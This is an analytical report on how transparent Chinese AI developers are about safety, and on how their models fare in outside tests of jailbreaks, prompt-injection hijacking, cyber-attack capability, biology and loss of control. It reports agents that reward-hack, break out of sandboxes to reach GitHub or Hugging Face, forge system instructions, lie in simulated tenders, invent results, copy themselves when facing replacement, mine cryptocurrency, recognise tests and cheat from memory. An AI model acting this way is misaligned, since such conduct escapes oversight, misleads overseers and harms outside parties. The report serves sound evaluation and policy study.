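Some testing appears to go unpublished. CAICT has tested Chinese models and found serious risks in some, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymises most of the results. A model can therefore appear among the 813 even if its developer, CAICT and perhaps a regulator all know that it had a poor safety result.

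The two are easy to confuse in DeepSeek's case. In its public document on how it trains its models, the company says it conducts safety evaluations and red-teaming and develops internal systems for managing risk. It also admits that it cannot fully prevent its models from producing false information. None of this counts under SemiAnalysis's rules, because the document gives no result for a particular model. The safety work rates as "claimed" on the three-value scale used for promises in the previous section.

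When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, the accompanying system card did not mention any safety evaluation before deployment. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* first states that the company "does not appear to have conducted" such testing, then concedes that it may have done the tests and kept them private. The second statement is the accurate one, but the article's complaint is still valid. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, so developers need to check for dangerous capabilities before release. Outsiders who cannot tell whether a developer checked have to plan as if it might not have. The silence also helps Americans who argue that Chinese developers cannot be trusted and that US companies should therefore race ahead.

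### What DeepSeek and others admit about their agents

DeepSeek has nevertheless published some of the least flattering results of any Chinese company. According to the China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, its technical papers report a jailbreak rate up to three times that of equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek claimed to have solved the problem with a "risk control system". If that system runs on DeepSeek's own service, it has no effect when someone downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

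The company's more recent disclosures concern reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. In the classic example, from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and used points to measure its progress. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets over and over. It earned more points than human players but never finished the race.

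With a modern agent, the consequences can spread beyond the game. Developers train and test agents in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems and usually from the internet. An agent that pursues only its score may look outside the sandbox for the answers. OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main cause of the July 2026 incident in which its agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

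In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville checked the technical papers that Chinese developers published in 2026 for what they admitted about similar behaviour. He found that all the developers were struggling with it, much as OpenAI and Anthropic are, but that some disclosed more than others.

- DeepSeek told the most. It reported that its model reached GitHub, a site for sharing code, by other channels after it had been denied access. The model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems.
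- Zhipu, like the electronics company Xiaomi, reported that its agents had used network access available from the sandbox to look for answers outside the test, including on GitHub.
- Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its training systems because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". It did not mention any tendency to leave the sandbox. When a US start-up tested K3 in August in a sandbox that allowed access to some websites, the model went straight to GitHub.
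- MiniMax was the most opaque. In its blog posts about M2 and M3 it was candid about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in chatbots, but silent about sandboxes.

Alibaba has studied the problem in published research. In June 2026 its Qwen team published a paper on how to reward coding agents reliably, and concluded that sustained training towards an imperfect objective inevitably leads to reward hacking. In late September another paper, from the business group that includes the Qwen team, compared the company's Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu, and found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox to look for answers. Alibaba's ranking of a competitor as worst warrants some suspicion, but the company also reported that its own model made such attempts. It did not measure how many succeeded.

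DeepSeek has also described how it mitigates reward hacking by agents, which Concordia AI covered in its October newsletter. Reward hacking is a promising topic for safety coordination because developers in both countries have this fault in their training methods, it wastes computing time as well as reducing safety, and several developers have already described it publicly. A foreign company could exchange findings on it with a Chinese one without asking that company to admit anything new.

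None of the papers Colville read disclosed an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or harming an outside party's systems, and no outside evaluator has shown a Chinese model doing either. This is weak evidence that no such incident has occurred. Companies publish technical papers when they want to present a model, and their managers choose what to include. The public first learned of the Hugging Face incident from the victim, and only later from OpenAI. Colville considers disclosure by either the victim or the developer less reliable in China, where companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

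Tencent's documented practice is different. Its scanner for AI software components protects users from attackers but provides no information about how a Hunyuan model behaves.

### Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 through its own products and its API, which lets other companies' software use the model, but held back the weights. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports the company's explanation that it needed about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to the best of his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

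For GLM-5.3, Zhipu kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and extended the later training with more tasks, environments and computing power. Cyber capabilities, which Zhipu had not set out to improve, then improved faster than it expected. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the model card has a section headed "Emergent Cyber Capability" and that the card places the greatest gains "further up the exploitation chain", in the later steps that turn a flaw into an attack.

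Zhipu's own figures show the change. The last column is for Mythos 5, which Anthropic makes available only to vetted organisations.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into working attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in 2 hours / 6 hours) | 29 / 39 | 105 / 130 | 181 / 247 |

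Nobody had independently verified these results at launch. They are also partly advertising, since Zhipu presented the model as an open alternative to Mythos for people who defend software. But they give outsiders a result on a dangerous capability, with a date and a named flagship model, which SemiAnalysis rarely found. They cover only one of the three areas it looked for, leaving out biology and loss of control.

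Zhipu trained the model to reject malicious tasks, added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users in a "trusted access" programme. It released the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the launch. Anyone who ran the model on their own machines could then use it without the screening and monitoring, and could try to train away the refusals.

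Zhipu's licence is more restrictive than the MIT licence and is an attempt to keep some control over the model after release. *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (IlSoftware.it, 2026) reports that companies selling access to the model must pass a security review by Zhipu once their revenue exceeds a certain threshold. Zhipu could enforce this against a large cloud provider, which is easy to identify and has a legal department. The requirement would not stop a criminal group that hosts its own copy, though the hardware needed might, since Cornelißen puts the minimum at 217 GB.

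Working with security teams in China, Zhipu used the system to identify 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and rated 1,097 of them medium or high in severity. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* describes a public ledger in which the company tracked them. At launch, 53 findings were public and the rest were under embargo while Zhipu notified the projects. Colville reports that the company later took the ledger off its website and announced that future findings would appear through state vulnerability databases. He reads this as a sign that Chinese laboratories can disclose only as much as the government lets them. Whatever the reason, outsiders lost a source they had just begun to use.

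The GLM-5.3 release is the best documented case of a Chinese company changing its plans because of a dangerous capability, but it is only one case. Zhipu had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in June, so outsiders had no threshold for judging whether two weeks of work was enough. By late November, Willison was writing about its successor, GLM-5.4. Only Zhipu's handling of later models can show whether GLM-5.3 was an exception or the start of a regular practice. A company that discloses its work on one subject also may not do so on another. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that Zhipu had reported no results on whether attackers could hijack the model when it worked as an agent.

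Moonshot has also curbed offensive cyber use of Kimi, Concordia AI reported in late October 2026. According to Willison, the company offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API first and promised the full weights by 4 November. Limits that exist only on Moonshot's servers won't apply to downloaded copies. A gap between API access and the release of weights isn't necessarily a safety measure, since companies have commercial motives for selling access first. Zhipu's delay stands out because the company publicly tied it to security work.

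### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades three Chinese companies on the same scale as US and European ones. The summer edition, published in July, rates nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents and benchmark results up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in each area from A to F against absolute standards, and the institute averaged their scores. The experts included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing.

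The table gives the overall grade and score (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0) and the grades in four of the areas.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
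| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

One company each from the United States, China and Europe failed, and the institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one. The failing grades fit that conclusion, but the top three companies are all American, and the best Chinese score is more than a full grade below third place. The five US companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74. A company's country is therefore a fair guide to its grade, though xAI is a large exception.

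Zhipu and DeepSeek both scored lower than in the previous edition, when each had a D. The reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They credited Zhipu with being more transparent than its Chinese peers and with having some working arrangements for responding to incidents, but wrote that it has no published safety framework. The institute's own indicator had listed one in November 2025, so this largely settles the disagreement over Zhipu's Seoul commitment in favour of those who had found no framework.

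The grades use evidence only up to early June, so they don't cover GLM-5.3 or the admissions about reward hacking that came later in the year. They also leave out six of the nine main Chinese developers, including ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot.

### Does the index reward publishing in English?

A common objection to such rankings is that they measure how much a company publishes in English, not how safe it is. The objection makes two claims, and one is stronger than the other.

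The index clearly rewards publication. Reviewers can only grade the evidence they have, so a company that tests thoroughly in private looks the same as one that does not test. The grades for current harms support this to some extent. Four of the nine indicators in that area are benchmark scores, which measure how a model behaves regardless of what its developer publishes. Zhipu and Alibaba got a C- in that area, better than Meta and xAI and close behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Zhipu and Alibaba each got an F in risk assessment, which depends on what companies disclose about their tests. Their grades are probably lower there partly because they do more safety work than they publish.

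The claim about English is weaker. Mistral and xAI face no language barrier with foreign readers, and both failed. Chinese developers write model cards and technical papers that foreign analysts read and quote. Every company could also use the survey to supply unpublished evidence, and Zhipu did so, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. At least one reviewer reads Chinese and knows China's institutions well. The panel may even have been lenient, because it remarked that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the regulations they work under rather than their own leadership.

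The indicators are, however, biased towards foreign institutions. Half of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary participation in particular schemes: the G7's reporting process, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, an open statement on superintelligence, and the institute's own survey. The AIIA commitments are not among them, although far more Chinese companies signed those. A company that posted its practices on CAICT's website in July 2025 could reasonably feel that it had shared information and received no credit. Adding a Chinese scheme would be a fair correction, but it probably wouldn't raise any company's grade much, because the F grades in risk assessment come from missing test results, and the practices that CAICT summarises don't include any test results.

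### Safety as compliance, and signs of change

The reviewers' harshest remark about the three Chinese companies was that leaving everything to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. This fits the view of safety as compliance that Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai. Conference conversations are soft evidence, but the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控* gives a similar account of how Chinese companies are organised. Until recently, most of them placed their model teams' safety and alignment work inside the company-wide compliance system. (Alignment is the effort to make a model act as people intend.)

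How a company organises its safety work affects what it publishes. A compliance department writes for the regulator, and SemiAnalysis points out that China's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require frontier developers to assess or report on a model's capabilities. Researchers write papers because their reputations depend on them. This probably helps explain why the most candid Chinese disclosures, which are about reward hacking, come from technical papers by the people who train the models.

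By mid-October 2026, ByteDance's research unit, Seed, had set up a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness under Yan Lin, who reports to the head of Seed, Wu Yonghui. The earlier Responsible AI team and some chat-model staff are joining it. Its tasks include writing specifications for how models should behave, building evaluations, training, safeguards and monitoring. It is also to prepare for frontier risks, including the risk of models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the Shanghai outlet The Paper, Seed is the first frontier laboratory in China to have a separate department for safety and alignment.

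The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that ByteDance's Seed is recruiting ten researchers for its AI safety team, most of them in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Seed has promised the team computing capacity comparable to that of the teams that build frontier models. If ByteDance keeps that promise, the computing capacity will matter more than the ten posts, given the warnings from Shanghai that developers short of computing power skimp on testing. Seed also plans to work openly with outside research institutions and evaluators. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that ByteDance has since expanded its safety testing.

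So far ByteDance has only stated its intent, and by SemiAnalysis's standard it will have disclosed nothing new until it publishes a result for a model. But the department is already useful to a foreign company that wants to talk. Unlike a compliance office, it has a named head, some staff in California and a mandate to cooperate with outsiders, and it works on the same subject as a safety team at OpenAI or Anthropic.

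The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that Chinese safety research grew from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. Concordia AI keeps a database of this research. The podcast's host loosely estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month. He describes many of the Chinese papers as close counterparts of Western work. At one presentation, researchers displayed the logos of METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute as their inspiration. He also says a large Chinese technology company uses an agent to read American discussions of AI safety every day and report on them.

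These figures cover the whole country's research, not just its companies', and a university paper proposing a test does not mean that Alibaba or Tencent runs it. But the figures do indicate that Chinese developers can find people at home who know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Some of these people work at firms such as Fangcun. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* describes that firm's outside assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1. If a company publishes no such test of its flagship model, a shortage of local expertise is unlikely to be the reason.

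## Checking the companies' models against independent tests

Most of the leading Chinese developers release open weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download a model and test how it behaves without asking the company or relying on its claims. In this respect Chinese models are easier to check than the best US ones, although outsiders have more difficulty checking the Chinese companies themselves.

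### What outsiders can and cannot test

A tester downloads an open model's weights, runs the model on its own machines, gives it a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. The developer cannot watch the test, change the model halfway through or shut the tester out, and other laboratories can repeat the work on an identical copy. The developer of a closed model can do all three. When the China Media Project tested in 2025 whether chatbots would give dangerous instructions, OpenAI closed the project's accounts after a single prompt.

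However, outsiders learn nothing from a download about models that a company has trained but not released. They also get an open model at the same time as everyone else, so their results usually come too late to affect the release.

Training is also hidden from outside testers. Irregular, an AI security research firm, tested the officially released copy of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. In one exercise, Irregular asked the model to find flaws deliberately inserted into open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular could detect this recall, but it could not learn from the weights how Zhipu had chosen the training data or what behaviour Zhipu had rewarded.

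A tester with a downloaded copy also cannot examine the safeguards on the company's own service, such as filters and monitoring, without using the company's website or API. The China Media Project tested DeepSeek's website, where the company's "risk control system" was presumably active, and still obtained instructions that the service should have refused. It had the same result with Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max chatbot. Checks of this kind are rare. The Project's staff are media analysts, so their finding that the safeguards failed is more reliable than their judgement that the instructions were accurate.

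### Who runs the tests

Every tester has some interest in the result, and it helps to know what that interest is before reading the numbers.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests Chinese and foreign models in four areas (cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control) and gives each model a Risk Index for each area. The GPT and Claude families have consistently had low indices despite their high capability, so the index evidently reflects safeguards as well as capability. Concordia AI published its report for the first quarter of 2026 on 29 May and launched version 2.0 of the platform at the Shanghai conference on 19 July. Concordia AI's unflattering findings about Chinese models are more credible because it depends on good relations with Chinese companies and officials, and so had little reason to exaggerate them.

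CAICT is closer to the companies it tests, which it recruits through the AI Industry Alliance. For its 2026 assessments, it invited companies to register, planned the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results afterwards, as ChinAI reports. The tests cover coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones, agents and infrastructure. A voluntary test that ends in a certificate will tend to attract companies that expect to pass. CAICT acknowledges in its November 2025 report, as summarised in AI Safety in China, that Chinese benchmarks concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic law, policy and values, while foreign ones put more weight on frontier risks and malicious intent.

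The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested recent Chinese and Western models, including its own, against the yellow and red lines of the template it wrote with Concordia AI. It is therefore judging competitors' models by thresholds it helped to set.

The main tester in the United States is CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced CAISI's first results on DeepSeek in September 2025. It quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI also counted how often models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives, which is reasonable to measure but has little to do with catastrophic risk. The measurements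 may still be sound, and any bias is more likely to be in the choice of what to measure and which US models to compare with DeepSeek's.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested frontier models' cyber capabilities since 2023, and it explains the limits of its methods more fully than most evaluators do. It has no comparable mandate to show that one country is ahead.

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, focuses on the threat to US national security and mostly compiles other people's tests. Remler calls those who favour cooperating with Beijing on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of how the Chinese Communist Party uses AI safety. His complaint about the evidence is fair, though, because by June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months late.

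Private testers have commercial interests. Irregular and the Singapore safety evaluation laboratory Neo Research gain attention from striking findings. Anthropic, which has tested GLM-5.3, sells competing models.

### Misuse safeguards

The worst results for a Chinese developer come from CAISI's 2025 evaluation. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

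CAISI also tested hijacking in simulation, where an attacker plants malicious instructions to draw an agent away from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the US frontier models. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that in one exercise, attackers got V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none.

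The difference between 94% and 8% is probably because DeepSeek put less work into safeguards. The US models were generally more capable, but a modest lead in capability can hardly explain so large a difference. Remler finds the same weakness in R1, which refused harmful cyber requests at less than half the rate of GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5. He also says R1 matches those two models in technical capability. This cannot be right for Opus 4.5, because his own chart shows it setting a US record after GPT-5, which he rates well above R1.

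CAICT also found serious weaknesses. In July 2025 it released its assessment of 15 open coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. Against advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time. CAICT tested no US models, so we can't tell from its results whether Chinese models are worse. But the results show that a Chinese state institute with no reason to embarrass the industry shares the foreign testers' concern.

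ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* had earlier suggested that CAICT was narrowing its safety benchmark, but the newsletter later withdrew this criticism because it had missed the coding tests. The criticism compared the first round, in April 2024, which included questions about matters such as a model's desire for power, with the update for early 2025, which it described as covering only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). All fifteen models in that update hallucinated more than 10% of the time.

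Results from 2026 vary more between companies. Neo Research tried a well-known, three-year-old jailbreak on several Chinese models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that it worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Concordia AI's main finding for the first quarter of 2026 was that safeguards against misuse were improving.

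That improvement does not extend to cyber requests. Safeguards barely hindered UK AISI when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. The Straits Times reports in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that Anthropic found relatively simple methods could get around GLM-5.3's safeguards. Any safeguards Zhipu added to the weights during its two-week delay did not hold up well.

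Chinese models have therefore done worse than US ones on misuse safeguards, clearly in DeepSeek's case and less certainly in others. Part of the difference comes from the models being open rather than Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. US open models have the same basic problem. The fairest test would compare Chinese and US open models of similar capability, but CAISI's summary combines gpt-oss with the closed models in its 8% figure.

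### Cyber capability

Cyber is the best-tested subject. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so they must have tested a hosted copy. They could run only some of their usual tests because of the way K3 was hosted.

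One test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The highest level is full control of the target. The other, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table combines the institutes' results with the more exact percentages in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

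| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Vulnerabilities exploited to full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the best US models did so six or seven times. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation has no active defenders, so it does not show that K3 could successfully attack a well-defended company. In late 2025 Chinese researchers built a harder test, PACEbench, which includes real defences such as web application firewalls. None of the seven frontier models they tried got past these defences, though all seven are now at least a year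 old.

The GLM-5.2 score is a small check on Zhipu's honesty. When Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August, it reported the same 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Zhipu may have measured that score itself or copied a published one, but it did not lower the old model's score to make the new one look better.

Comparisons like these measure the most that the models can do. The institutes switched off the closed US models' system-level safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it. For an attacker choosing between the public versions, the US models' lead would therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

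Testers often express the gap between countries in months, and their estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ widely. CAISI found in its spring 2026 evaluation that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek had presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to the much newer Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, as well as the network simulation.

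| Model | Tester | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Cyber, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning together | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Network simulation | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Neo Research | Cyber, compared with Anthropic's Mythos | 3 to 6 months |
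| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Network simulation | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | NIST | Comparison with leading US systems | About 4 months |

Most of this disagreement comes from differences in what each tester measured. CAISI's eight-month figure covers five subjects, including mathematics, where V4 Pro nearly matched the leaders. UK AISI's two results suggest that V4 Pro is better at isolated tasks than at a long attack, though UK AISI treats the attack simulation as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than isolated tasks. Neo Research's figure is the hardest to compare because it estimates how far V4 Pro was behind Mythos, a model that V4 Pro did not match, while CAISI and UK AISI looked for the older US model that V4 Pro did match.

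Sources also disagree about whether the gap is widening. CAISI sees it widening across all subjects, and Remler sees it widening in cyber. UK AISI sees the cyber gap narrowing, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. An independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis shows the overall gap holding fairly steady.

This is partly a matter of units, because a gap measured in points can grow while the same gap measured in months shrinks. Suppose the leader gains 5 points a month and the follower is eight months, or 40 points, behind. If the leader speeds up to 10 points a month and the follower closes to five months behind, the gap grows to 50 points. A defender who needs to know how soon today's best attacking ability will be freely available should look at the gap in months. However, UK AISI warns that its results do not predict how quickly open models will match the large jumps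 that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

GLM-5.3 probably shortened that wait. Anthropic reported in September that the model built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. The House committee identifies the US model as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old, and argues that nobody can still assume a safe lag of six months. GLM-5.3 is "comparable to Mythos" only if that means the older version, because on Zhipu's own tests it was well behind the newer Mythos 5 in building attacks.

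In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. In a separate assessment with somewhat different tests, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten.

The best Chinese models at any given time are less capable of cyberattacks than the best US ones. But they may be more dangerous than US models of equal capability, because anyone can run them cheaply and without supervision. At advertised prices, one run of UK AISI's network simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about seventy attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, although V4 Pro got less far in each. The House committee also cites public reports that whoever breached several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese penetration-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model.

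### Biology

Testers have published much less about biological risk. UK AISI's comparison of open models covers only cyber capabilities, and UK AISI warns against using it to draw conclusions about other capabilities. The November 2025 CAICT report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, which AI Safety in China found surprising because CAICT's president had spoken publicly about their importance.

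The main evidence therefore comes from two Chinese programmes. On Concordia AI's platform, the highest Risk Index for biology rose by 38% over the year to late 2025, and the highest for chemistry by 17%. Scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early and then declined, while those for GPT and Claude models stayed low throughout. This suggests that Chinese models were doing worse than US ones but some of their developers were catching up.

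The Shanghai AI Laboratory's results are more reassuring. None of the models it tested, Chinese or Western, crossed a red line in any of its seven areas, including biological and chemical risk. The two programmes' results are consistent, since a model's risk can rise substantially before it reaches a red line. But the laboratory's template relies partly on question sets, and scores on those don't establish how much a model would help someone with practical lab work.

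In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched the new version of its platform only weeks earlier, so some of the rise may reflect the new tests, unless it rescored the older models by the same method.

### Loss of control

Chinese models do not appear to be worse than US models of similar capability here, but the tests are also the hardest to trust.

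Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents in September 2026 and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. Most of these were controlled experiments, often designed to provoke failures, and not all of the agents were built or operated by Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme* quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a US non-profit, who saw "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems".

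In one experiment, agents based on Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models competed for contracts in a simulated tender. Digital Trends' *Chinese AI agents are learning the same bad habits* reports that they made at least one false claim in 84% to 88% of sessions. The rate of deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points when they could learn from earlier rounds. US models did no better. In another study, agents running on Chinese and US models invented results when tools were broken or files were missing, instead of reporting the failure. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found that an agent system running on an Alibaba model copied itself without being told to, after learning that it was about to be replaced.

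Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet by itself or evaded shutdown, but two cases make it less clear what counts as an escape. ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, contacted an outside computer and mined cryptocurrency until security systems stopped it. Last Week in AI also lists a Moonshot model among four companies' models that reached the live internet in July and August 2026 during evaluations meant to contain them. The Moonshot case is probably the August test of Kimi K3 described in the previous section, in which the sandbox allowed access to some websites. If so, the evaluator left a way out, so the case does not show that K3 could break out of a secure sandbox.

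Some models also recognise that they are being tested. Neo Research adapted an Anthropic test in which a fictional situation threatens a model's goals or continued operation, and measured how often the model recognised the test and adjusted its responses. Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM-5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80%.

A low score is not necessarily a good sign. V4 Pro's reasoning showed that it had noticed the scenario was fictional, and the researchers thought it was too weak to act on this consistently. As Chinese models improve, they will probably recognise tests more often, which will make a clean result weaker evidence of safety. Test recognition is already a bigger problem with Claude than with any Chinese model Neo Research tested, though Neo Research's co-founder thinks Western laboratories have at least done more research on it.

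Irregular's work on GLM-5.3 suggests a partial remedy. Irregular told the model not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. A grader who checked only the answers would have counted these as successes, so Irregular advises checking the model's reasoning and actions too. Outsiders can do this more easily with an open model than with a closed one whose developer hides the reasoning.

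Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safety against loss of control had stagnated while safeguards against misuse had improved. Official priorities may be one reason for the stagnation. In its 2025 report, CAICT rated loss of control over very advanced AI a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk extremely severe but unlikely to materialize soon.

### How to read a test result

Five details determine how far a result can be used.

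1. Model version. Find the exact name and release date. On Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2, which came out only about two months earlier. CAISI's 94% belongs to DeepSeek's R1-0528 and is not a finding about V4 Pro.
2. Hosted or downloaded. A test of downloaded weights measures what anyone can do with the model. A test of the company's website also measures its filters, and the company may change those the next day.
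3. Language. A model may refuse a request in one language and comply in another. The China Media Project tested DeepSeek in English, whereas Chinese regulators are mainly concerned with what a model tells users in Chinese.
4. Safeguards on or off. Check this separately for each model in the comparison. Testers who want to know a model's greatest capability switch the safeguards off, and their results say little about how often the public version refuses.
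5. Comparison model. Look for one of similar capability, age and openness. CAISI's claim in 2025 that DeepSeek cost more to use than comparable US models rested on one small model, GPT-5-mini. In 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests.

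## Working out what a Chinese company is free to agree to

Only the company that built a model can provide information that outsiders can't get by downloading it, and Chinese law limits what a Chinese company may share. Commentary on those limits often mixes rules in force with drafts, press reports and guesses. A foreign company that also mixes them up may ask for something illegal, or fail to ask for something the law allows.

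### The rules in force

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers the public in China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC before launch. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data and keep politically forbidden content out of their services. If a service produces illegal output, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the matter.

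The Measures don't cover companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, as the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026). They normally don't apply to a tool for a company's own staff. Lawyers disagree about services sold only to other businesses, because the Measures don't define "the public".

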